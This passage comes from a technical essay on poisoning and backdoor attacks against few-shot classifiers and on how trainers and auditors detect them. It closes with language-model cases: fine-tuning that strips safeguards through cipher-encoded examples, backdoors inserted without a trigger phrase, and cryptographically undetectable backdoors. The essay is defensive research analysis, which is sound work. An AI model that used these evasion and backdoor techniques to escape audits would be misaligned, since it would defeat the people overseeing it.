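| Baseline++ | 89.1% | 65.5% | 71.4% |
| MAML | 81.2% | 63.6% | 65.2% |
| ProtoNet | 60.1% | 61.6% | 69.9% |

The ProtoNet result is the most striking, because the four dirty-label attacks never got above 21% on it, which is about chance. A backdoor evidently doesn't require training on the support set, as long as the altered images move the prototypes in the right direction. Benign accuracy fell by six to eight points on Baseline++ and ProtoNet, which suggests that the changes also disturb the features in ways the toy calculation leaves out.

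The attack succeeded 77.1% of the time with a single image per class, a setting in which a dirty-label attack would leave some class with no correctly labelled example. Success rose with the number of images and levelled off above 15 per class. Liu and colleagues say this is because the task by then resembles ordinary supervised learning. Another plausible reason is that the attacker alters every image, so adding images doesn't raise the poisoned share. It only averages out the peculiarities of individual photographs, which matters less as the set grows.

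The new attack outperformed older clean-label attacks. An earlier hidden-trigger attack succeeded only 26.8% of the time on Baseline++ and 21.7% on MAML. TUAP, which leaves a visible trigger on correctly labelled images, reached 34.8% on Baseline++ but 77.1% on MAML, close to the new attack, with benign accuracy five points lower. Liu and colleagues don't give the share of images poisoned in these comparisons, and the older attacks may have altered only a few, so it is hard to tell how much of the advantage comes from the new attack's design and how much from altering the whole set.

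### Whether the attacker can know the encoder

Each of these results depends on the attacker computing features with the victim's own encoder. Xu's group and Liu's group both name this as a limit of their work. Feature collision has this dependence because, as *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) explains, two images that lie close together in one encoder's feature space may lie far apart in another's. According to *Bullseye Polytope*, feature collision tends to fail when the attacker doesn't know the encoder.

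Oldewage and colleagues tested the assumption by computing poisoned images on one encoder and using them on another. The encoders had nearly the same design and were trained on the same data in similar conditions. The main difference was that only the attacker's encoder adapted to the support set. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100.

| Share of the set altered | Attacker's encoder: no attack | Joint | Swap | Different encoder: no attack | Joint | Swap |
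|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 68.8% | 32.4% | 44.6% | 55.1% | 51.7% | 48.4% |
| 50% | 54.5% | 3.6% | 6.6% | 40.1% | 28.9% | 29.9% |
| 100% | 54.2% | 3.2% | 4.9% | 39.1% | 10.2% | 9.0% |

On the different encoder, the joint attack did no better than the swap attack. With 20% of the set altered, it lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, about half the drop from the swap attack, compared with 36 points on the attacker's own encoder. The 20% figures come from a variant that kept changing the clean images while computing the attack, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others. The joint attack apparently exploits details of one encoder that even a closely related encoder doesn't share. Oldewage and colleagues tried several remedies, of which relabeling the attacker's copy of the support set to match the victim's predictions helped most. This requires some access to the victim's classifier,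 and it also improved the swap attack.

The bottom row is more worrying, because an attacker whose changes are invisible has no reason to alter only half the set. With every image altered, accuracy on the different encoder fell from 39.1% to about 10%. But on the paper's scale, each pixel in these tests could move by 30% of its range, about ten times the limit that Liu and colleagues used. Oldewage and colleagues call these changes "mostly imperceptible", which seems overstated. In a test on ImageNet with a limit of 10%, the joint attack lowered the different encoder's accuracy by only 3.9 points and the swap attack lowered it by 10.0.

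Oldewage and colleagues conclude that their attack can't be used in real life because it transfers poorly to other models and attackers rarely have access to the internal workings of the victim's model. That is reasonable for a classifier that someone has meta-trained privately. It is much less convincing for a group that uses a popular public encoder such as CLIP, because an attacker who guesses the encoder doesn't need the attack to transfer.

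The attacker's guess about the encoder must still be right when the victim trains the classifier. Poisoned photographs already posted online don't change when users move to a newer encoder, and the small differences in Oldewage's experiment weakened the attack. An attacker can hedge by computing the changes against several encoders, as *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* proposes. This should help most when only a few encoders are in common use.

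There is little direct evidence about current practice. Lai and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the robustness of CLIP's few-shot adapters to poisoning remained underexplored, and their study calculates guarantees for a new classifier instead of measuring attacks on existing ones. The 2025 backdoor in federated prompt tuning succeeded against CLIP's frozen encoders, but it used wrong labels. Wang and colleagues tested a relevant target, a simple classifier on a public encoder, but did not limit the size of the changes. The threat to someone who downloads 25 photographs and a standard encoder is therefore plausible, but its size depends on how far invisible changes can move the features of modern encoders.

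## Finding bad examples inside a small support set

Liu and colleagues write that wrong labels in a few-shot task "can easily be detected and corrected by the victims". They infer this from the high poisoning rate in such tasks. A high rate makes an inspector likely to come across a wrong label, but the inspector still has to recognise it as wrong.

### A spot check of ten photographs

Suppose five of the conservation group's 25 photographs have wrong labels, and somebody checks ten of the 25 at random. The chance of picking at least one of the five is

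$$1-\binom{20}{10}\Big/\binom{25}{10}\approx 0.94$$

The table compares this with other cases.

| Training set | Share of labels wrong | Chance that ten checks include a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 25 photographs, five wrong | 20% | 94% |
| 25 photographs, one wrong | 4% | 40% |
| Very large set | 20% | 89% |
| Very large set | 4% | 34% |
| Very large set | 3% | 26% |
| Very large set | 0.1% | 1% |

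The 94% supports Liu and colleagues, but it is mostly due to the high rate of wrong labels. When the rates are equal, a spot check works only slightly better on a small set than on a large one. The group can also check the other 15 photographs, and it needs to, because ten checks include only two of the five wrong labels on average, and all five less than 1% of the time. By contrast, the owner of 50,000 photographs with 50 wrong labels would need about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding even one.

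### How well people recognise bad examples

These figures assume that the checker recognises every wrong label on sight. Liu and colleagues illustrate their claim with pictures of poisoned support sets in which wolves are labelled "bowl", but they did not test any inspectors. A kaka labelled "kea" would be much harder to spot than a wolf labelled "bowl", because the two parrots look alike.

Liang and colleagues chose a less obvious example, the set of 25 images with two wrong labels in each class. They concede in an appendix that people can generally find the mislabelled images "with some scrutiny", largely because people already know what the classes look like. They add that correctly labelled ImageNet pictures can also look like mistakes, because some show an object from an odd angle or several objects at once.

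Some of ImageNet's labels are probably wrong. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found 150 images out of 10,000 for which no annotator chose the official label. If miniImageNet, which takes its images from ImageNet, has the same 1.5% rate of wrong labels, about 31% of its supposedly clean 25-image support sets contain at least one.

The most useful measurements of human inspection come from a study of larger sets, *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022). Forty-eight experts from three data-labelling companies each inspected 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of them poisoned, and judged whether each image was clean and matched its label. The study covered 16 attacks, with three experts for each.

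The experts caught 91.67% of the poisoned images when the attack changed only the labels, and about 89% when it changed both the labels and the pixels. When it changed only the pixels, they caught less than 14%. They also flagged 9.13% of the clean images, so they were only slightly more likely to flag an image poisoned only in its pixels than a clean one.

Suppose these rates held for the bird photographs and each judgement were independent. If five of the 25 labels were wrong, a complete check would catch all five about 65% of the time, and would also flag about two correct photographs. If only one label were wrong, the check would probably catch it, but would again flag about two correct photographs. A clean set would produce at least one false alarm 91% of the time. These estimates may be too pessimistic, because somebody with 25 photographs can study each one for longer than an expert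 with 1,000. They may also be too optimistic, because the experts were looking for everyday animals and vehicles and knew that some images might be bad.

People can miss bad examples even in a very small set. *Image Scaling Attack Simulation* (2024) tested people on seven images, three of them altered by an image-scaling attack, which hides a second picture that appears when software shrinks the image. Only 57.29% of the participants identified the three attacked images, and 37.11% wrongly marked clean ones. Most had noticed some problem with the training images, but only two directly said that somebody had tampered with them.

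Liang and colleagues note that few-shot learning is useful in fully automated systems that learn many new classes, where a person can't realistically check every support set. A service that built 10,000 classifiers like the conservation group's would have 250,000 labels to check.

### What the photographs reveal without an inspector

Software can look for wrong labels by comparing the photographs' features. As in the feature-collision calculation, σ is the spread within a species and *D* is the distance between two species' centres. The average squared distance between two photographs is 2σ² if they show the same species and *D*² + 2σ² if they show different species.

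Suppose that *m* of the *K* photographs labelled "weka" actually show keas. For each photograph, the software calculates the average squared distance to the other *K* − 1 photographs in the class. On average, the figure for a kea exceeds the figure for a weka by

$$\frac{K-2m}{K-1}\,D^2$$

When each class has only one photograph, there are no others in the class to compare it with. If the photographs labeled "kea" and "kaka" look very alike, one label might be wrong, but the two birds look alike anyway, and there is no way to tell which label would be wrong.

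With two photographs and one error, the formula gives zero. The photographs differ, but the distance between them doesn't show which one is wrong. Only the rest of the support set can help. If one of the two "weka" photographs closely resembles both "kea" photographs, it is probably a kea. But if the wrong photograph shows a bird from outside the support set's classes, such as a pigeon, neither "weka" photograph resembles another class, and the comparison doesn't identify the error.

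With three or more photographs in a class, a wrong one can be identified by comparing it with the majority. The comparison uses each photograph's average squared distance to the others in its class. If *D* is the distance between species, a single kea among wekas scores higher than the wekas by 0.5*D*² in a class of three, 0.75*D*² in a class of five and 0.89*D*² in a class of ten. Two keas in a class of five score higher by only 0.25*D*², because they resemble each other. If the two wrong photographs show two different species, the gap is 0.5*D*², so scattered errors are easier to find than concentrated ones.

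If three of the five photographs labelled "weka" show keas, the wekas stand out instead of the keas. A trainer who deletes the photographs that don't fit will delete the correct ones.

There is some evidence that two correct support images can help identify a third that is wrong. Liang and colleagues trained a network to compare support images and give less weight to those likely to be wrong. In 3-shot tasks with one wrong image per class, it recovered about 60% of the accuracy that removing the wrong images would have restored to ProtoNet.

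Treating every disagreement as an error works less well, because photographs of the same species vary. Tan, Chong and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers*, classified a held-out support image using the remaining support images. On clean data, ProtoNet assigned the image to its own class 67.9% of the time on miniImageNet and 84.3% on CUB, a dataset of bird species. At these rates, the method would flag eight of 25 correctly labelled images on miniImageNet and four of 25 on CUB. A better encoder would reduce false alarms.

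### When two explanations fit equally well

No test on the features and labels can find the errors if two classes have exchanged half their examples. Suppose there are four photographs of keas and four of kakas, and two of each have the other bird's label. Software may be able to sort the eight photographs into two piles of four, but each pile has two "kea" labels and two "kaka" labels. Four labels are wrong whether the first pile shows keas or kakas, so the data support both explanations equally.

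More generally, exchanging *m* labels from each class produces the same pattern as exchanging *K* − *m*, with the class names swapped. In a 5-shot task, exchanging one label from each class looks the same as exchanging four. If all five are exchanged, all ten labels are wrong, but the photographs still fit their classes perfectly, as they would if none had been exchanged. Software can distinguish these cases only by assuming that most of the labels are right, and that assumption has to come from outside the support set.

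Researchers who study noisy labels describe errors with a transition matrix *T*, which contains the probability that an example of each true class receives each label. If two classes exchange a share *a* of their labels,

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}1-a & a\\ a & 1-a\end{pmatrix},\qquad \det T = 1-2a$$

The determinant is the factor by which the same exchange shrinks the distance between the two prototypes. At *a* = ½ the determinant is zero, so *T* has no inverse. According to *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021), the noise is then too great to recover the true classes by inverting *T*. The paper adds that unless we assume each class's correct label is its most common one, every reordering of the class names may give another solution. Five birds have 120 possible orderings.

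Collecting more photographs from the same source would not resolve the ambiguity, because it depends on the share of labels that were swapped. A small set is more exposed only because a few errors can make that share large enough to cause the ambiguity.

### Knowledge from outside the set

A verified example can show which name belongs to which pile. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) explains that the transition matrix generally can't be determined without a further assumption, commonly that each class has an "anchor point", an example whose true class is certain. If the encoder separates the five bird species cleanly, one verified photograph identifies its whole pile. Four verified photographs of different species are then enough to identify all five piles, because the last pile gets the remaining name.

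The verification has to be reliable, though. Zeng and colleagues tested a detector that learns from 100 trusted images. It caught 99.95% of the poisoned images when all 100 were clean, but only 3.11% when one of them was backdoored. A person checking the trusted images could easily miss one, since the experts missed about 11% of the poisoned images that had both wrong labels and altered pixels.

A person who knows the birds brings the same kind of outside knowledge. Class names also provide it if the encoder connects images with text. CLIP, for example, can compare a photograph with the class names without using the suspect labels.

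The comparison is only as reliable as CLIP's predictions for the classes involved. At the zero-shot accuracies in Wu and colleagues' experiments, a trainer who questioned every label that differed from CLIP's prediction would question about one in seven correct labels for cat and dog breeds and more than half of those for textures.

CLIP is more useful for naming a group of photographs than a single one. If it picks the right one of two names for 80% of photographs, and its mistakes are independent, a majority vote over five photographs is right 94% of the time. But if CLIP systematically confuses keas with kakas, voting won't help.

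### Methods designed for large datasets

In large datasets, the order in which a network learns its examples can also help identify wrong labels. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared methods that find wrong labels using the predictions a network makes during training. One popular rule, from a method called Co-teaching, treats examples with a low loss as clean and the rest as suspect. It works because networks tend to fit correct labels first and memorise wrong ones later.

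The most reliable score in their tests was the margin by which the network prefers another class to the given label *ỹ*:

$$\max_{k\neq\tilde y} z_k - z_{\tilde y}$$

Here $z_k$ is the network's score for class *k*, which Pickler and colleagues derive from its probabilities averaged over all of training. A positive margin means that the network scores another class higher than the labelled one. No method was best in every setting.

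With 25 photographs, there may be no useful period before the network memorises the errors. Encoders typically produce hundreds of features per image, so a linear classifier can usually fit any assignment of labels to 25 photographs perfectly. The wrong labels then have the same low loss as the right ones. Liang and colleagues warn that networks can't be relied on to learn the correct examples first when there are so few. They also consider estimating a transition matrix from a handful of examples an ill-posed problem. For five classes, the matrix has 20 independent probabilities, nearly as many as the 25 labels.

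In *RNNP*, Mazumder, Singh and Namboodiri (2020) tested Co-teaching+ and JoCoR, two methods designed for large datasets, on few-shot tasks. Each method trains two networks, which help each other select examples that are probably clean. The researchers started from copies of FEAT, a pretrained few-shot model, and trained them on each task's support set. The table gives accuracy on 5-way miniImageNet tasks with 40% of the labels wrong.

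| Method | 5-shot | 10-shot |
|---|---|---|
| FEAT with no correction | 65.1% | 74.4% |
| Co-teaching+ | 59.3% | 68.2% |
| JoCoR | 59.9% | 68.6% |
| RNNP | 71.0% | 79.7% |

Both large-data methods did about five or six points worse than doing nothing about the bad examples. Mazumder and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which is plausible, since each method retrained a whole network on 25 or 50 images. They don't report results for retraining on the same images without trying to select clean ones, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from poor selection and how much from the retraining itself.

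RNNP clusters the support images' features without changing the network. It mixes the features of images with the same label to create extra, unlabelled points, then groups all the points around the class averages. A mislabelled image often ends up in the cluster of its true class. In four randomly chosen tasks, the clustering corrected many of the wrong labels.

RNNP's benefit nearly disappeared when Liang and colleagues tested it with a much smaller encoder. In 5-shot tasks with 40% of the labels wrong, RNNP scored 51.6% and plain ProtoNet scored 51.4%, whereas in the original study RNNP had improved ProtoNet's score from 64.6% to 69.0%. The encoders probably explain much of the difference. ProtoNet scored 80.5% on clean data in the original study and 68.3% in the later one, so the classes were presumably less distinct and harder to cluster in the later study.

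### Filtering the images to find hidden changes

Looking for images that don't fit their class can fail completely when an attacker has altered the pixels. Tan and colleagues studied an attacker who makes faint changes to all five images of one class so that the classifier no longer recognises new images of that class. The altered images resemble each other in feature space even more than clean ones do, so a check based on consistency alone would rate the poisoned class above a clean one. On miniImageNet, ProtoNet assigned a set-aside image to its own class 99.9% of the time after one such attack, compared with 67.9% for clean images.

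Tan, Chong and colleagues (2020) had proposed a way to use this in *Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering*. Their method tests one class at a time:

1. Set aside one of the class's five support images at random, to act as a query.
2. Classify it using the other four images as that class's support set, and record the classifier's raw scores for all the classes.
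3. Pass the four images through a filter that changes ordinary images very little but disrupts faint, deliberate alterations.
4. Classify the set-aside image again, using the filtered images.
5. Add up the absolute differences between the two sets of scores, and flag the class if the total exceeds a threshold.

If *S* stands for the four images, *q* for the one set aside, *r* for the filter and *h* for the classifier's scores, the total is

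$$U=\lVert h(r(S),q)-h(S,q)\rVert_1$$

Filtering clean photographs of wekas should barely change the scores. If an attacker has altered all five photographs, filtering four of them removes much of the alteration, and those four no longer match the fifth.

The best filter was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Tan and colleagues trained theirs to preserve the image's features as well as its pixels, because an ordinary autoencoder detected attacks poorly. A simpler filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, was nearly as good.

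The table gives AUROC scores for detection in 5-way 5-shot tasks. AUROC is the probability that a poisoned class gets a higher total than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The PGD attack here can change each pixel by at most 12 on the scale from 0 to 255. CW-SGD is instead designed to keep the overall change small. RelationNet and CAN are few-shot classifiers that learn how to compare a query with the support images.

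| Classifier | Dataset | Autoencoder, PGD | Autoencoder, CW-SGD | Median filter, PGD | Median filter, CW-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | miniImageNet | 0.999 | 0.973 | 0.998 | 0.945 |
| ProtoNet | CUB | 0.999 | 0.942 | 0.997 | 0.929 |
| RelationNet | miniImageNet | 0.999 | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.936 |
| RelationNet | CUB | 0.997 | 0.974 | 0.983 | 0.899 |
| CAN | miniImageNet | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.963 |
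| CAN | CUB | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.985 | 0.986 |

These scores are excellent, but they depend on the filter. Adding random noise worked almost perfectly for ProtoNet against PGD on miniImageNet (0.998) and failed completely for CAN against CW-SGD (0.007). The method also needs the classifier's raw scores. When Tan and colleagues used only the predicted classes, with the autoencoder as the filter, the result for ProtoNet against CW-SGD on miniImageNet fell from 0.973 to 0.558.

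Detection was weaker when the attacker altered only one of the five images. In one out of five random splits, the altered image is set aside and the filter is not applied to it. Tan and colleagues suggest averaging over several splits. They also found that altering one image did less harm than altering all five.

A detector can score well and still raise many false alarms in practice. Tan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold so that, for example, 5% of clean classes exceed it. If the classes were independent, a task with five clean classes would then trigger at least one false alarm about 23% of the time. If only one task in a hundred were poisoned, there would be more than 20 false alarms for every real one.

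The attacks in these tests targeted only the classifier. An attacker who knew which filter the trainer used could try to make changes that survive it. Tan and colleagues also did not test the method on wrong labels, and it probably would not find them, because an unaltered photograph of a kaka keeps its features after filtering, whatever its label. The filter and a human inspector therefore complement each other, since people catch most wrong labels but miss most changes to the pixels.

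### What a trainer can see

Liu and colleagues classify backdoor attacks by whether the labels are correct and whether the trigger is visible. The table extends this classification to other kinds of bad data. Most of the last column is inferred from the geometry above, and only the row on faint changes to one class is based on a direct test.

| Error or attack | What a person who knows the classes can see | What software can find in the support set |
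|---|---|---|
| A few random wrong labels | Images of the wrong class | Images that don't fit, from three per class |
| Two classes with all their labels exchanged | Every image in both classes is wrong | Nothing, without outside knowledge |
| Backdoor with wrong labels and a visible patch (BadNet) | Images of the wrong class, and a repeated patch | Images that don't fit, unless a strong trigger makes them alike |
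| Backdoor with wrong labels and a faint trigger (Blended, Refool, WaNet) | Images of the wrong class | The same as for BadNet |
| Backdoor with correct labels and a visible trigger (TUAP) | A repeated pattern | Possibly a change after filtering |
| Faint changes to every image of one class, with correct labels | Almost nothing | A change in the scores after filtering |
| Hidden backdoor in all 25 images, with correct labels | Almost nothing | Possibly a change after filtering |
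| Backdoor in the encoder, with a clean support set | Nothing | Nothing, because the images and labels are genuine |

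## What an auditor can establish from the data, the model or both

An auditor usually starts after training is finished and may receive the support set, the classifier, both, or only the classifier's outputs for queries. Researchers have mostly studied such audits on large image datasets and language models, so their results need some adaptation before they apply to a classifier built from 25 photographs.

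### The labelled data alone

FLIP is a hard test for an auditor who has only the data, because it plants a backdoor by changing labels and nothing else. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, designed it with crowd workers in mind, who label images that somebody else supplies. No training image carries the trigger. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker trains a model on a conventionally backdoored copy of the dataset, with the trigger on some images, and records the model's parameters as training proceeds.
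2. The attacker looks for labels that would make the original, unaltered images push the parameters in the same direction. Suppose that one training step on the backdoored data moves the parameters from $\theta_k$ to $\theta_{k+1}$, and that a step from the same point on the unaltered images moves them to $\phi_{k+1}$. The attacker adjusts the labels to make this ratio as small as possible:

$$\frac{\lVert\theta_{k+1}-\phi_{k+1}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k\rVert^2}$$

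3. The labels at this stage are probabilities over the classes. The attacker picks the images whose probabilities most favour a wrong class and gives them that class as their label.

A network trained on these labels changes much as the backdoored one did, and learns to respond to a trigger that its training data never contained. With 2% of CIFAR-10's labels changed, the attack succeeded 99.4% of the time and lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.8 points.

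Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied how an auditor could find wrong labels. They used FLIP to change 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels (3%). The resulting networks classified 99.7% of trucks with the trigger as deer in one attack and 94.7% of dogs as cats in another. Their auditor has the images and labels but no trusted examples, and doesn't know whether an attack took place.

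They compared two main ways to score a label. The neighbour score is the share of an image's 20 nearest neighbours in feature space that have a different label. The prototype score measures how much better some other class fits the image:

$$p(i)=\max_{c}\, f_i^{\top}\boldsymbol\mu_c - f_i^{\top}\boldsymbol\mu_{\tilde y_i}$$

Here $f_i$ is the image's feature vector, $\tilde y_i$ is its label, and $\boldsymbol\mu_c$ is the prototype of class *c*, with all vectors scaled to length one. Because wrong labels shift the prototypes, a refined version drops the 20% of images in each class that are furthest from the prototype and recalculates it.

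Dey and Islam then ran the same neighbour test on the same dog-and-cat labels, and changed only the network that supplied the features.

| Source of the features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, frozen | 0.967 |
| Same design of network, trained on correct labels | 0.995 |

AUROC here measures how well each method separates wrongly labelled images from correctly labelled ones, and the first result is little better than guessing. The last row is a control, not a usable defence, because an auditor who had the correct labels wouldn't need to look for wrong ones. It shows that this kind of network can produce excellent features for detecting wrong labels. The poisoned network's features failed because training had adjusted them to fit the wrong labels.

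The advice to use a frozen encoder applies only to tests that compare an image with its label. Activation clustering, an older method, looks for two separate groups of images within a class, without comparing the images with their labels. In the "cat" class, it scored 0.903 on the poisoned network's features and 0.122 on DINOv2's, because only the poisoned network had learned the trigger.

Dey and Islam also deleted the suspicious images and retrained the network. The table compares the refined prototype score with SPECTRE, a method that searches the poisoned network's features for unusual examples.

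| Attack | Method | Images deleted | Ordinary accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Prototype score | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Prototype score | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

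The 24.3% rate is well above the roughly 6% of dogs with the trigger that would be classified as cats even after training on correct labels. The difference between the two attacks probably arises because dogs look more like cats than trucks look like deer. Dey and Islam found 265 dogs that an attacker could relabel "cat" without most of their neighbours having a different label, but no trucks that could be relabelled "deer" in this way.

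### Better detection, worse model

A method can be better at ranking suspicious labels overall and still leave a more dangerous model. On the dog-and-cat attack, an established method called Confident Learning had a slightly higher AUROC than the prototype score (0.959 against 0.951). But when each method was used to delete the same number of images, the backdoor worked 67.3% of the time after Confident Learning and 25.7% after the prototype score. The results can differ because AUROC measures the ranking of all 50,000 images, while deletion removes only about 5%, the images ranked most suspicious.

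The prototype score was also easier to evade. When an attacker knew the scoring rule and chose wrong labels to stay below the threshold, the prototype score found only 1.4% of them, while the neighbour score found 58.5%. An attacker evading the neighbour score with the same level of caution could change only 5 labels, compared with 579 for the prototype score.

Dey and Islam also conclude that beyond some point, catching more poison stops helping. When the attacker evaded the prototype score, one audit caught 28.4% of the wrong labels and another caught 45.0%, yet attack success was 24.2% and 22.2% respectively, a difference within the random variation between runs. But both audits left more than half of the wrong labels in place, and having to evade the score had already weakened the attack. The result is therefore stronger evidence that a partial clean-up achieves little than that a thorough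 clean-up would achieve little.

One recommendation is to judge an audit by the retrained model rather than by its detection score. This is good advice for researchers, who know the trigger and can measure attack success. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can retrain the model but can measure only its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### The same tests on 25 photographs

ProtoNet and linear probing keep the encoder frozen, so the suspect labels can't distort its features. With MAML, an auditor would need to compute the features before the network adapts to the support set. A small classifier on frozen features also trains in a fraction of a second, compared with about an hour for Dey and Islam's network, so an auditor can refit it leaving out one photograph at a time and see which predictions change.

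The 20-neighbour test fails in a 5-way 5-shot task, though, because each photograph has 24 others to compare with and only four of them share its label. At least 16 of its 20 nearest neighbours must therefore have a different label, even if every label is correct. All 25 photographs would score 0.8 or more, so the threshold of 0.5 that Dey and Islam used would flag the whole support set. The test becomes useful again with four neighbours. If one kea has the label "weka" and the encoder separates the species well, that photograph scores 1 and the others score at most 0.25.

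The prototype score needs a different correction, which is to leave each image out of its own class average. An image contributes about one part in 5,000 to that average in CIFAR-10, but one part in five in a 5-shot task. Suppose that two keas have features with a cosine similarity of 0.75, as do two kakas, and that a kea and a kaka have a similarity of 0.70. A kea wrongly labelled "kaka" then has an average similarity of 0.75 to the photographs labelled "kea". Its average similarity to those labelled "kaka" is (1 + 4 × 0.70)/5 = 0.76, because one of the five is itself, so the wrong label appears to fit better. Leaving the photograph out of the "kaka" average lowers the second figure to 0.70, and the auditor can then detect the error.

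The audit also needs an encoder whose features suit the kind of image being checked. A nearest-neighbour classifier using DINOv2's features labels 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without further training. But Dey and Islam warn that their audit may not work on medical scans or satellite pictures, and people often use few-shot learning for such unusual material.

An auditor of many classifiers can draw on more data than an individual trainer. If hundreds of groups have built bird classifiers, the auditor can pool their photographs of keas and kakas so that every photograph has plenty of neighbours.

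### The data and the model together

An auditor who has both the data and the model can use the data to decide what to ask the model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) automates this for companies that let customers fine-tune a language model on their own data. Here the attacker is a customer who wants to remove the model's safeguards without alerting the company. One such attack needs only ten training examples, each harmless in isolation.

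The auditing agent was a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, with tools to read the training data, query the model before and after fine-tuning, run tests and write code. It chose how to investigate, then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. In one case, the training data taught the model a cipher. The agent worked out the cipher from three examples and used it to send both models a harmful question. The original model gave a confused reply, but the fine-tuned one gave a harmful answer.

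The test covered eight attacks and five harmless jobs, each audited 20 times with each set of tools. The table gives the share of attack audits that ended in an alarm.

| Agent's access | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and queries | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, with safety tests adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% | 57.6% |
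| The same, with data summaries and code as well | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Querying the models was almost useless without the training data, because many of them misbehaved only in response to a particular phrase or cipher. The data contained clues to the trigger, and most of the improvement came from tests based on those clues.

As with the filtering test for support sets, most alarms would be false if attacks are rare. Suppose that one job in 1,000 is malicious. The share of alarms that are real is then

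$$\frac{0.562\times 0.001}{0.562\times 0.001+0.01\times 0.999}\approx 0.05$$

Out of 100,000 jobs, the agent would catch 56 of the 100 malicious ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms. The 1% false alarm rate is uncertain because it corresponds to a single false alarm in the 100 audits of harmless jobs for each set of tools. A true rate of 5% would not be surprising. At 5%, only about 1% of alarms would be real.

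Some false alarms had a reasonable basis. For instance, a model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although nobody intended this. Egler and colleagues also point out that a strong enough auditor can prompt a harmless model into misbehaving. A version in which one agent reviewed the work of ten others caught 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, using only the training data and queries.

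False alarms matter less for few-shot classifiers because a person can check a flagged support set in minutes. If the same rates held for 100,000 support sets of 25 photographs each, people would have to check about 26,000 photographs instead of 2.5 million, and would find a little over half of the poisoned sets.

### Queries to the model and its base

Sometimes an auditor can't see the training data. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, audited fine-tuned language models using only their outputs and those of the base model, the version before fine-tuning. The attacker makes the model insert certain content whenever it performs a particular task, such as mentioning Guatemala whenever it writes a verse. The attack uses no trigger phrase, and the auditor knows neither the task nor the content.

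The method first narrows down the task. For each of 141 candidate tasks, it gives both models the same prompts and compares the probabilities *p* and *q* that they assign to the next word fragment, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p,q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another, so the total is zero when the models agree exactly. Harmless fine-tuning also makes them disagree, so the method keeps the three tasks with the largest differences and examines the responses themselves. It raises an alarm if some word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses to a task and in none of the base model's.

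Sun and colleagues tested 216 poisoned models, each trained on 1,000 harmless examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The method identified the right task for 56 of 108 Llama models and 61 of 108 Qwen models. In many of the misses, the attack had barely worked. The method identified the right task for 45 of the 53 Llama models that produced the attacker's content at least 60% of the time. It also flagged one of 30 clean models, because the phrase "make sure" kept recurring in that model's dialogue summaries.

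The method needed the base model to distinguish poisoned models from clean ones. Without that comparison, even when given the task to examine, it flagged 107 of the 108 poisoned Llama models but also 28 of the 30 clean ones. It also needed the poisoned task to be on its list of candidates. When that task was missing, it classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. Access to the models' internal states did not help unless the auditor also had clean fine-tuned models for comparison.

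A bird classifier gives an auditor much less information. It outputs only five class names and their probabilities, and a frozen encoder provides no earlier predictions about keas and kakas for comparison. The auditor could use zero-shot CLIP as a baseline instead, or fit a second classifier to trusted photographs. Large disagreements on ordinary queries might then point to mislabelled classes, though not to a backdoor with a trigger.

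### Backdoors that no practical audit can find

Better tools would not close all of these gaps. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect.

One backdoor construction defeats auditors who can only query the model. It uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer adds a component to the model that checks whether some inconspicuous part of the input, such as the lowest digits of its values, forms a valid signature. If it does, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. An auditor would have to forge a signature to find even one input that triggers the backdoor.

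Another construction, for networks whose first layer has random weights, defeats auditors who have the complete model and all its training data. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. To detect this, an auditor would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

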